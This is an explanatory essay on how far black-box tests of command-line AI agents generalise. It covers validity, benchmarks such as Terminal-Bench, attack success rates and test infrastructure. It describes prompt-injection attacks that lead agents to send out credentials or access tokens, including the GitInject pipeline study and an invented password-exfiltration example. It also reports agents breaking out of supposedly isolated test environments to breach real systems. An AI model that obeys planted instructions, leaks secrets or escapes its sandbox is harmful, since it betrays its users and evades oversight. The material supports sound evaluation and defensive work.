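# How far black-box tests of command-line AI agents generalise, and how to report their limits

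## Command-line agents, black-box tests and the claims they can support

A command-line agent is a language model that acts mainly by running shell commands and reading their text output. The shell is the program that interprets typed commands, and an agent can use it to search files, edit code, install software, start services and reach other machines. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two examples. Programmers use them for jobs such as fixing a bug or setting up a project, though in principle they can do most things a person could do by typing.

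People who want to know whether such an agent works, or whether an attacker can turn it against its user, usually have to test it from outside. In these black-box evaluations, they set the agent tasks or attack it and record what it does, without seeing the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its full reasoning or the filters that the provider runs on its servers. The result applies to one system, on one set of tasks, in one period, but almost everyone reads it more broadly. A security team wants to know about its own installation, and a regulator may want to know about agents as a class.

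### One request, from prompt to finished file

Many products have a command-line window without being command-line agents. In their survey *Terminal Agents*, Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ask whether commands are the system's main means of progress on a job, whether their output shapes what it does next, and whether removing the terminal would materially change the work. They ask these questions about each kind of job separately, since the same product may do one job through the shell and another through a web browser.

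*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a small request through OpenAI's agent. The user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project. Before the model receives this request, the harness (everything around the model that makes it an agent) builds a much longer prompt that includes it. The prompt lists the tools the model may call, including one that runs shell commands. It also describes the sandbox, the restricted area in which those commands run: which folders the agent may write to, whether it can reach the network, and when it must ask the user first. Standing instructions from the user's files come next, then the current folder and the type of shell, and finally the request.

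The harness sends this prompt to OpenAI's servers, where the model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool. Here the request is to print the README. The harness runs that command on the user's machine, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole thing back. This cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds of commands, until the model returns a message to the user. Bolin points out that the main output is often the code the agent has written or edited on the machine. The final message is only a report that the work is done, so a tester has to check the code itself.

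A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when the conversation in a long job nears that limit, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a session may get lost in this step. An agent that followed a rule in a ten-minute test may therefore no longer have that rule in its input after three hours.

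Permission rules may be the most important part of the harness in a security test. Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool, so tools that the user connects from outside services have to enforce their own limits. Claude Code has several permission modes. In one, it asks before every file edit and shell command. In another, a classifier (an automated filter) reviews most actions in the background and blocks the ones it rates as risky. The same model, reading the same malicious file, could do damage in one mode and stop at a confirmation prompt in another.

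The environment consists of the files, installed programs, credentials and network connections that the commands touch. Model, harness, settings, tasks and environment together make up a configuration, and a score applies to the whole configuration. A report that says only "Model X scored 60%" therefore leaves out most of what produced the score. Bin and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the literature, noting that a better score may come from how the harness handles context or retries, without any stronger reasoning in the model.

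### What an outside tester can see

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a system and observe its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers everything, including the network's internal activity and the means to retrain it. Black-box testers sometimes also get the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

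Command-line agents are easier to test as black boxes than chatbots are, because each command and output leaves a trace and testers can inspect the state of the machine afterwards. Claude Code saves every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's disk. The Codex harness is open source, so testers can read the code to see how it builds a prompt.

Most of the hidden parts are on the provider's side. In Bolin's example, the model's reasoning arrives as a short summary and an encrypted block that only the server can decode. The server also inserts a system message, the highest-ranking instruction in the prompt, and the user's software does not control its content. When Codex shortens a long conversation, part of what the server returns is also encrypted.

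Filters on the server can change which model is being tested. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that detect suspicious security-related traffic to GPT-5.3-Codex and route it to the less capable GPT-5.2, and it warns that legitimate work may occasionally trigger them. Security benchmarks send this kind of traffic. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes classifiers that can decline requests to several Claude models. The refusal comes back as a normal response rather than an error. If the tester's software has enabled fallback, another model answers instead, and later requests in that conversation may go straight to that model for about an hour.

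*Fallbacks*, by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that both companies disclose which model responded and that Inspect, the institute's testing framework, records this for every response. Testers can use that record to separate the affected trials from the rest, but if they keep only pass or fail, they may be averaging two models' results without knowing it.

Some interventions have left no such field for testers to record. In June 2026 the software developer Simon Willison quoted a passage from Anthropic's system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Fable 5 in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). The passage describes measures that limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at building frontier language models, without notifying the user. After an outcry, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make these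 safeguards visible and that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". While the safeguards were hidden, a poor score on such tasks could have come from a weak model or a deliberately limited one, and the response contained no marker that a black-box tester could use to distinguish them.

Charnock and colleagues point out more generally that the guardrails on a released product can hide how capable the underlying model is. This isn't a flaw in the test for a company deciding whether to install the product, because the company will get the guardrails too. But the same test may badly understate what the model could do for someone who has removed them.

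### Pass rates, attack success rates and refusals

Capability tests usually report a pass rate, the share of trials in which the agent completes the task according to the benchmark's check. Security tests report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under a stated success rule and number of attempts. For command-line agents, the attack is often a prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a file or a web page, to divert it from the user's task.

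Capability benchmarks score a refusal as a failure even if the agent could have done the work, while attack tests count it as a success for the defence. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists refusals among the reasons why capability scores come out too low. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes that most studies of jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests it should decline) equate safety with refusal, and that researchers increasingly question this.

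An agent's apparent resistance to an attack needs more scrutiny than a chat model's, because an agent acts as well as talks. It may run half of the attacker's commands and then write a polite refusal. It may refuse the user's harmless request along with the planted instruction. Or it may try to carry out a six-step attack and fail at the third step, so that a low attack success rate reflects incompetence that the next model may not share. Reporting the agent's pass rate on the same tasks without an attack makes a security result much easier to interpret.

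### Where readers take a result

Readers apply a published result to deployments, models and attackers that the test did not cover. In other deployments, the same agent works on different code with different permissions. The other models are typically the tested model's successor or a rival product. Other attackers may have more time than the tester had, or know more about the target.

Time changes all three at once. Anthropic notes that from Claude Code version 2.1.283, every interactive terminal session starts in the mode in which a classifier reviews actions. Before that, only sessions on certain subscription plans did. Two tests "on default settings", one before that update and one after, could have examined different permission rules even though the model was the same. Models also change while their product names stay the same, and attackers read the published results. The date and version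 numbers are therefore part of a finding.

In the terms of experimental methodology, a test result can lack internal or external validity. A result has internal validity if the score reflects what the test was supposed to measure in the system under test. An agent that finds the answer key online gets a high score without demonstrating the skill, so its result lacks internal validity. A result has external validity if it holds for systems, settings and people other than the ones tested. An agent may have the skill the benchmark measures and still be useless in an office where the work looks different.

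Whether a limitation affects internal or external validity depends on the claim being made. Kirgis and colleagues, who use the terms in roughly this sense, illustrate this with a token limit. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and testers often cap their number to control cost. Suppose a benchmark of cyberattack tasks stops each agent at a tight cap, when some agents would have succeeded with more tokens. If the benchmark is meant to measure an agent's general capacity for such attacks, the cap distorts the measurement, which is a problem of internal validity. If it is meant to measure only this model in this harness with this token budget, the measurement is sound, and whether the result holds for anyone with a bigger budget is a question of external validity.

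Under the first diagnosis, the tester has to raise the cap and rerun the tests. Under the second, the tester has to report the cap next to the score and make no claims about attackers who can exceed it. A tester who never decided what the benchmark was measuring can't confidently do either.

(Readers who come from clinical or social research will know a finer division. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), written for studies with human participants, keeps internal validity for the question of whether the AI caused an observed difference, and puts the question of whether a measure captures the intended skill under construct validity.)

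### Four claims, and what each one needs

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish descriptive claims, which summarise what happened in the test, from inferential claims, which generalise to a wider population, and evaluative claims, which judge something to be superior or safe. For command-line agents, four claims of increasing ambition are useful, and one invented example can illustrate them all. A user asks an agent to repair a failing test in a software project. A tester has planted an unrelated instruction in the project's contributor guide, and an agent that follows it will send a file of dummy passwords to a server the tester controls.

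The least demanding claim is that something happened once, such as agent A sending the file in one trial. To support it, the tester needs the log of commands, the server's record that the file arrived, the versions and settings in use, and some assurance that the planted instruction was the cause, which a control trial without the instruction would help to give. The tester doesn't need statistics. Red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, often aims at what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof", which they exempt from their criticism of badly measured rates. The vendor has something to fix whether the failure occurs one time in three or one time in a thousand. But a single trial in which A ignored the instruction shows almost nothing.

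A claim about the success rate for one configuration needs more support. Suppose the tester repeats the attack across 60 repair tasks, with one attempt at each, and A sends the file in 12. "Twelve of 60" describes the results, and it is accurate if the tester counted every trial, including crashes and refusals. "A's attack success rate is about 20%" is an inference. It assumes that these 60 tasks and their planted instructions fairly represent a larger pool, and it needs a margin of error. With 12 successes in 60 independent trials, a standard 95% interval is roughly 12% to 32%. The claim also needs the number of attempts. If each attempt had the same independent 20% chance, an attacker with five attempts at a task would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Both figures can be correct, but readers can't tell which kind of rate a report gives unless it includes the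 attempt count.

The third claim is that A does better than B. The tester runs agent B through the same 60 tasks, and B sends the file in 21. That is 35% against A's 20%, which looks decisive. Yet if one treats the two sets of trials as independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +31 percentage points, so a tie remains possible. (An analysis that pairs the results task by task may do better.)

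Making a fair comparison between two agents is harder than accounting for sampling error. Both agents must face the same attack, the same number of attempts and the same success rule, and published comparisons often don't meet these conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a study of chat models that reported 89% success for its own jailbreaking method against 31% for an established one. The study used the best of 392 sampled responses per goal to calculate the 89%, but only one response per goal for the 31%. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts about 98% of the time, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is stronger. The models in that study are old and were not agents, but the arithmetic applies to any system whose output varies between attempts.

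The judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether an attack worked, can also manufacture a difference. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate the tester should expect to measure is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems. The invented test largely avoids this problem, since the file either reached the server or did not. When the attacker's goal leaves such a physical trace, testers of command-line agents should check the trace rather than judge the agent's prose.

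If agents A and B differ in both model and harness, even a sound comparison tests them only as whole products and cannot show which component caused the difference in results. Which agent is better also depends on more than one measure. If A resists more attacks because it abandons a third of all legitimate repairs, many teams would prefer B.

The most ambitious claim is that command-line agents as a class are safe, or that they are unsafe. Supporting it requires a definition of "safe", a sample of agents and deployments that represents the class, and attackers who resemble real ones, including those who revise an attack after watching it fail. The invented test has two products, one type of planted instruction and one tester. It can refute the statement that agents of this kind always resist such instructions, since a single counterexample is enough. It cannot show that most of them fail.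 Nor can it show that any of them is safe, because a safety claim also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single study as informative about a specific configuration. That advice fits agent tests at least as well as the human trials it was written for, and most single black-box tests should stop at the second or third claim.

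### Writing the claim down first

Testers should write down the intended claim, and the population it is about, before the first trial, because the claim determines the design. An existence proof needs a good log and perhaps a week of creative attacking. A rate needs a task sample drawn from a defined population, and a comparison needs matched attempt counts from the start. Chouldechova and colleagues found that design mistakes of this kind are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the researchers logged their data in great detail. They had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing records were not detailed enough. Writing the claim down first also guards against overclaiming. A tester who set out to find one failure and found twelve will be inclined to report a rate, even though the twelve came from wherever the attack seemed likely to work.

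For security tests, Chouldechova and colleagues propose a threat model that makes a good template. It has three components: the criteria for a successful attack, the distribution of attacker goals from which the test cases come, and the conditions, such as the attacker's resources and knowledge of the target. A report on a command-line test should add the configuration and the dates. For the invented case, the note might read: "We want to estimate how often agent A, at this version and in its default permission mode, sends a credentials file to an outside server when a project's documentation contains an instruction to do so. The population is routine repair requests on our company's repositories. The attacker gets one attempt per task, cannot see the agent's responses and does not revise the instruction." Anyone who later wants to cite the 20% for a different agent, a different company or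 a more patient attacker can then see what the test did not cover.

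## Matching the tasks and the test environment to the deployment

The scope note for the invented test defines the population as routine repair requests on one company's repositories. A test can represent that population only if its tasks and environment resemble the company's working conditions in every way that would affect the result. The note should therefore also describe the test's tasks and environment.

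### Describing the deployment

The description of the deployment should cover the work people will give the agent, the repositories it will work in, what it may do without asking, what it can reach over the network, and when a person has to approve something. It should also include the session length and the machine that runs the commands. It is better to base the description on records than on memory. A team that already uses an agent can use its session files, and a team that doesn't can use its issue tracker and build server settings.

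Suppose the tester in the invented example couldn't get permission to use the company's private code, and took the 60 repair tasks from public projects instead. The comparison might then look like this:

| Feature | Intended deployment | Test | What follows for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Repairing failing tests, upgrading dependencies, adding small features | Repairing failing tests | Claim the rate for repairs only |
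| Repositories | Private, mostly Java, about 200,000 lines each | Public, Python, under 5,000 lines each | Direction of error unknown; add tasks from private code |
| Session length | Up to three hours | About ten minutes | Early instructions may drop out of long sessions; untested |
| Permissions | A classifier reviews most actions | Same mode, same version | Matches |
| Secrets within reach | A key that can publish releases | A file of dummy passwords | Same action, much greater harm |
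| Network | Internal servers only | Open internet | Test probably overstates this attack |
| Human approval | A developer reads the finished change before merging it | None | No protection here: the file leaves before anyone looks |
| Machine | 8 GB of memory | 32 GB of memory | Pass rate may be lower in use |

The row on human approval has to say what the person sees and when, as well as "yes". At this company, the developer approves the finished code, after the agent has already sent the passwords. A reader who knew only that a person gives approval would wrongly discount the 20% attack success rate.

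For some rows the tester can predict the direction of the error. In the deployment the file would have no route to an outside server, so the test probably overstates the risk from this attack. The direction is harder to predict for the repositories. In a huge codebase, an agent might miss a planted instruction because it never opens the file, or it might follow more planted instructions because it reads more files. The entry for that row is therefore "unknown", and testing a dozen tasks from the company's own code would do more to establish the direction than testing another hundred from public projects.

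### Where benchmark tasks come from

Many evaluators of command-line agents start from a public benchmark, usually Terminal-Bench. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, which people wrote by hand, inspired by real workflows (Merrill, Shaw and colleagues, *Terminal-Bench*). *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the four parts of each task: an instruction in plain English, a container (a sealed-off set of files and programs in which the agent works), a script that checks the outcome, and a reference solution that proves the task is possible. The tasks include compiling code, training models and configuring systems.

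Writing tasks by hand lets a benchmark's builders control quality, but it also lets them choose what counts as terminal work. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) complain in *TerminalWorld* that experts tend to write puzzles to make a benchmark hard. They started instead from terminal sessions that people had recorded and shared on the website asciinema. A language model inferred each person's goal from the transcript and wrote an instruction describing the desired end state. An agent then rebuilt the software environment and wrote tests. The researchers kept a task only if the full reference solution passed the tests, while doing nothing and running incomplete versions of the solution both failed. They obtained 1,530 tasks from 80,870 recordings and reviewed 200 of the tasks by hand for a "Verified" set.

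Of the 1,280 different commands in the benchmark's reference solutions, 91% do not occur in Terminal-Bench. But Chu and colleagues overstate the benchmark's authenticity when they call it "authentic by construction". Fewer than 2% of the recordings survived the filters, which removed very short sessions, Windows and proprietary software, and anything involving a full-screen text editor. They also describe most of the recordings as planned showcases, so the messy debugging common in daily work was scarce even before filtering. For the Verified set, they deliberately favoured longer tasks with more specialised tools. Three of the researchers compared 150 of the generated tasks with the original recordings and judged, by majority vote, that 136 preserved the person's intent.

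Both benchmarks consist mostly of tasks much smaller than a software project. For *LongCLI-Bench*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) selected 20 long tasks from 958 university programming assignments and 50 workflows from real research and engineering. These tasks average 104 source files and more than 15,000 lines of code, compared with less than one file and 228 lines in Terminal-Bench 2.0. They estimate that an expert would need over 1,000 minutes for each task, compared with about 207 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. They also ran the candidate tasks through Codex and removed the ones it handled well. Low scores on the remaining tasks are therefore partly a result of this selection and can't be used to estimate how agents do on long projects in general.

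Some newer benchmarks more closely match the work done in particular workplaces. Terminal-Bench-Science takes 70 tasks from researchers' own workflows. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses ten tasks from private codebases that the company licensed from other businesses, including work on billing and tax calculations. The best configuration, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, completed 38.8%. Ten tasks are very few, and Specific Labs is a vendor. But agents can't have seen these codebases on the public internet, which is also true of the code most companies would give them.

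### Do scores and rankings carry over?

Absolute scores transfer poorly, even between versions of the same benchmark. Terminal-Bench 3.0 replaced the old task set with 74 harder tasks covering a wider range of work. The maintainers published results for six models on both versions 2.1 and 3.0, and all six scored between 50 and 62 percentage points lower on 3.0. The table compares some of these results with those on Terminal-Bench-Science.

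| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 34.4% | 22.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 3.3% |

None of these numbers is "the" success rate of Claude Fable 5 at the command line. The order of the models, though, is the same in every column. That is decent evidence that a ranking can survive a change of subject matter, with the qualification that the same team built all three benchmarks with much the same methods. (The order isn't perfectly stable. Grok 4.5, which the table leaves out, came second of six on version 2.1 and fourth on 3.0.)

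Chu and colleagues' result is much less reassuring. They compared eight models' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and TerminalWorld's Verified set and found a correlation of only 0.20, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise exactly in step and 0 that they have no linear relation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on TerminalWorld, with 62.5%. GPT-5.5 led on Terminal-Bench with 82.7% but scored 53.5% on TerminalWorld, behind two models with openly available weights that had scored in the sixties on Terminal-Bench.

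This is weak evidence that the two benchmarks measure different skills. The Terminal-Bench scores came from the developers' own reports, and the settings did not always match. GPT-5.5 had run in Codex CLI at "xhigh" reasoning effort, whereas Chu and colleagues ran it in Terminus-2, a reference harness from the Terminal-Bench team, at the default medium effort. Without GPT-5.5, the correlation rises to about 0.57. Eight models are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and a standard 95% interval around 0.20 runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8. Four of the models had matching harnesses and effort settings on both benchmarks. Their order differs between the two, but their TerminalWorld scores lie within 3.5 points of each other, and the sampling error on 200 tasks is about 7 points either way.

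TerminalWorld more convincingly shows a gap in particular skills. In 55.3% of failed trials, the agent never called a specialised tool that the reference solution used. One agent spent 56 rounds assembling a document file byte by byte, although the right conversion program was installed on the same machine. A company whose work depends on such tools would learn more from the category scores than from the overall score. Averaged over the eight models, pass rates ranged from 87.5% on setting up environments to 28.1% on performance optimisation.

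The version of a benchmark also affects the score. The release notes for version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026) list faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. In nine, software that the task downloads had changed since the task was built. Eight gave too little computing power for at least one valid approach, and in others the instructions didn't match the tests. After the repairs, the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 rose by 12.1%, though the agent had not changed. Version 4.0 fixed 19 more tasks and removed eight, including two that the newest models always solved and two that models refused. *Agentic Coding*, by Snorkel AI, puts the number of remaining tasks at 66. Snorkel AI, which contributed tasks to the benchmark, already lists a version 4.1. The maintainers now change the first digit of the version number whenever an update requires new trials, so scores from 3.0 and 4.0 are not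 comparable.

### The machine is part of the test

An agent's test result, unlike a chatbot's answer to an exam question, can depend on how much memory the test computer has, because the agent installs and runs programs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures this effect. The company had noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in its own computing cluster.

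The cause was how the cluster enforced resource limits. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's cluster treated this amount as both a guarantee and a ceiling, and killed any container that exceeded it, even for a moment. The official leaderboard ran on a service that allowed short spikes. Two laboratories could therefore follow the published specification and still run different tests.

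To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks in six set-ups, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit at all. Scores in the least and most generous set-ups differed by 6 percentage points, more than the gap between many neighbours on a leaderboard.

Most of the 6-point rise in the pass rate came above three times the recommended amount. Between the recommended amount and three times that amount, infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the pass rate changed no more than chance would explain. Most of the trials that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway. Above three times the recommended amount, infrastructure failures fell by only another 1.6 points while the pass rate rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes can't account for all of the gain. The agent also began to succeed with approaches that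 need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages or running heavy test suites.

One task asks for a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing the standard Python tools for data analysis. This works when the memory limit is generous, but when it is tight, the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any code. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the tight limit. The memory limit therefore partly determines which AI model scores higher, and readers can't see this if a tester reports one score without the limit.

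The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to open-source projects, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic replicated the direction of the main result on several of its own models but did not rigorously test other models. It advises publishing both the guaranteed amount and the ceiling, and doubting leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match.

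Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted Anthropic's method. Its maintainers gave the agents enough resources that the limits no longer affected the scores, and set an eight-hour time limit for every task, which leading models rarely or never reach. This works well for comparing models, because fewer failures come from the machine. It works less well for the company in the example, which wants to know what the agent can do on build servers with 8 GB of memory. A tester working for that company should set the same 8 GB limit, even if it lowers the score.

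Some infrastructure failures depend on the harness too. In the TerminalWorld experiments, the testing software had to install most agents inside each container, and about a tenth of the tasks used operating systems so old that the installation failed. Chu and colleagues report that OpenHands, an open-source harness, passed 45.0% of all tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and 57.3% of those it could attempt. The first figure is more relevant to a company with old servers, which can't use an agent that won't install on them. The second is fairer for comparing harnesses on modern machines.

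### Attacks on live pipelines

In security tests, the environment alone can determine the result. Many software projects use automated pipelines, in which a server fetches code and runs checks on it whenever someone proposes a change (a pull request). Agents now work in these pipelines as reviewers. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) searched the code on GitHub, the largest site for hosting software projects, and found about 30,300 pipeline files that refer to Anthropic's agent for this purpose, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's and 1,600 that refer to Google's.

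Security researchers often test prompt injection in simulators, where the agent asks to run a command and the testing software makes up a plausible reply. Isbarov and colleagues instead created temporary GitHub repositories, ran the real pipelines in them, and then checked what had happened to the repositories. Of 69 possible routes of attack, 14 worked in the live pipelines and 55 failed. They then gave the same 69 routes to three simulators.

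AgentDojo, the best of the simulators, predicted only 4 of the 14 successful attacks, and it also predicted success for 8 routes that the real system blocked. The other two, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, predicted that every attack would fail. Their predictions still matched the live results more often than AgentDojo's (79.7% against 73.9%) because most attacks did fail.

The simulators erred in both directions because they lacked parts of the real machine. Some attacks depend on credentials that a pipeline stores on the server, and a simulator without those credentials has nothing to leak. A sandbox or network rule on the real server stops other attacks, but the simulator has neither. Isbarov and colleagues deliberately included both kinds among the 69 routes, attacks that exploit the server's live state and attacks that its sandbox blocks, and these are the kinds a simulator is most likely to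 get wrong. The percentages therefore don't give an error rate for simulators in general, and the researchers point out that none of the three simulators was designed for pipelines. The comparison does show that a clean result in a simulator is poor evidence about a system with parts the simulator leaves out.

The attack's success also depended on where the attacker's text entered the system. Isbarov and colleagues placed the same instructions in a pull request's description or in a configuration file that the harness reads as guidance from the project's owner. In ten of fourteen paired comparisons, with the model and pipeline unchanged, the attack succeeded through the file but failed through the description. A tester who tried only descriptions would have concluded that several of these agents resist injection.

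Changing the hosting site could also reverse a result. One attack on Claude Code, meant to reveal an access token through the pull request description, failed in all five runs on GitHub and all five on GitLab but succeeded in all five on Hugging Face. The researchers had to adapt the scenarios to each site, and five runs are few, but a change from none to all is unlikely to be luck. They suspect that the agent on Hugging Face does not separate an outsider's text from the owner's instructions, but they did not examine its internal workings to check.

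GitInject covers pipelines that run without a person's approval, which is a different deployment from a project that requires approval for each run. The researchers also changed one setting in Google's published pipeline to give it access to the project's secrets when an outsider proposes a change. They consider this setting natural for projects that want full automation. Their attack on the secret key for Google's model depends on it, so that result does not apply to a project that kept the original setting.

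### When a tester calls an environment isolated

Cutting agents off from the network also makes tests less like real work. Chu and colleagues did this for every task container, although system administration and cloud work often need network access. Terminal-Bench 3.0 allows internet access but tells agents not to look for solutions, because recent models may otherwise fetch published fixes, as Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* observed.

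A tester can also be wrong about how isolated an environment is. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of hacking skills. About 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

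After these incidents, a report that calls its test environment "isolated" should give evidence. The tester should list every connection the environment had, including those to the model provider and to any store of software packages, and say who controlled each one. Before the trials, someone should try to reach outside systems from within the environment. During the trials, a system the agent can't alter should record outgoing traffic. "We blocked all traffic except to these two addresses, and our logs show no other connections" is a weaker claim than "the environment was isolated", but a reader can check it. If an agent got out, the tester should report the affected trials separately, because they no longer measure behaviour in the environment the report describes.

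### Passing the tests and getting accepted

In deployment, people may reject an agent's work even when it passes the tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks in which a solution counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. Four developers who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 AI contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They would have rejected about half of those that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in maintainers' own decisions. If that share held across the benchmark, an agent that scored 60% would produce a change that a maintainer would accept on about 30% of tasks.

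METR does not present this as a limit on what agents can do, because the agents had no chance to revise their changes after criticism, as a human contributor would. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the share may be quite different for current agents. The finding is best read as a warning against inferring useful work from pass rates. It comes from three well-run open-source projects, whose standards may be higher than those of an ordinary company.

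In LongCLI-Bench, the best agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, completed 16.7% of the tasks alone. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 completed 61.7% when a person gave it a plan beforehand and answered up to three requests for help, and 55.0% when it received test results from its earlier attempts but no human help. The assisted score is therefore more relevant than the solo score to a team whose developers work alongside the agent, but not to one that leaves it running overnight. Feng and colleagues also found that agents broke something that had worked before in between 12% and 30% of trials, depending on the agent. A benchmark that tests only the requested change would not detect this.

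Evidence from everyday use is thinner. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a dataset of 456,000 pull requests that agents submitted to 61,000 repositories, of which people accepted between 35% and 64%. They contrast this with scores of over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and maintainers reject sound contributions for many reasons, such as no longer needing them. But the dataset records a decision that the agent's users care about.

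ShellBench is a benchmark of personal tasks involving emails, calendars and bills. Its builders based it on how people use agents, drawing on more than 10 million anonymised interactions, according to UA.News' *Agenci AI nie wykonali ponad jednej trzeciej prób codziennych zadań*, which cites a TechCrunch story. In about 10% of the trials with a correct overall result, the agent still broke at least one safety requirement, which a simple pass rate would not show. The benchmark does not fully match everyday use, because its builders did not run the models in the harnesses of several consumer products.

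### Realism and control

Gorinova and colleagues, who work at the software company Tessl and have built their own harness, argue that coding benchmarks are misaligned with real software work. Like Bin and colleagues, they object when readers credit the model alone with a configuration's score. They add that tests based on one reference solution penalise equally good alternatives and can't measure whether the code suits the rest of the project. Developers often ask an agent to choose a design, whereas SWE-bench tasks begin with a clear description of a bug and end with a known repair.

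One objection is that agents must be compared under controlled conditions. If two agents work in different companies, nobody can tell whether the agent or the company explains the difference in results. Anthropic's resource experiment supports this objection, because a difference in memory alone was enough to produce a false lead in the scores. Gorinova and colleagues accept more of the objection than their title suggests. They want to keep end-to-end scores, but they also ask benchmark maintainers to require details of the harness and environment, accept several forms of correct solution, and measure the parts of the system separately.

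The remaining disagreement is about whether an agent that wins under standard conditions will also win in use. Models rank in the same order on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, which suggests that it often will, but LongCLI-Bench suggests otherwise. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 were 1.7 points apart when working alone and 11.7 points apart when given a person's plan and guidance. With 20 tasks, that difference could be partly chance, but the solo comparison would have been little help to a company choosing an agent for supervised work.

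The critics have the better case on absolute success rates, since no public score in this section is a usable forecast of how often an agent will succeed in a particular company. Public benchmarks are still good enough to produce a shortlist. The tester can then have both realism and control by running both shortlisted agents under the same conditions on the company's own repositories, with its real permissions, its 8 GB servers and a developer available to answer questions. The obstacle is the time needed to build the tasks. Feng and colleagues spent an average of 40 hours on each of theirs, so most companies will have to manage with a dozen or two and accept wide margins of error.

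## Deciding how many trials are needed, and reading a result with no failures

A company that can build only 20 tasks from its own repositories can still run each one several times, which takes machine time but no extra work on the tasks. How much these reruns narrow the margin of error depends on whether the company wants to know about those 20 tasks or about its repairs in general.

### The same tasks again, or new tasks of the same kind

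Suppose agent A completes 12 of the 20 tasks, a pass rate of 60%. If the company reran the same tasks, A might complete 11 or 14, because it doesn't take the same steps every time. If the company drew 20 other repairs from its issue tracker, the score would also vary because some sets of 20 are harder than others. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) models both sources of variation in a benchmark score by randomly drawing first how difficult each task is for the model, and then whether the model succeeds on each attempt.

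Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) give the two targets separate names in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those.

The average score over the tasks estimates both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but the margins of error differ. The usual calculation divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of tasks. NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of AI 800-3, says the resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even when the same data don't show which would do better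 on similar tasks outside it.

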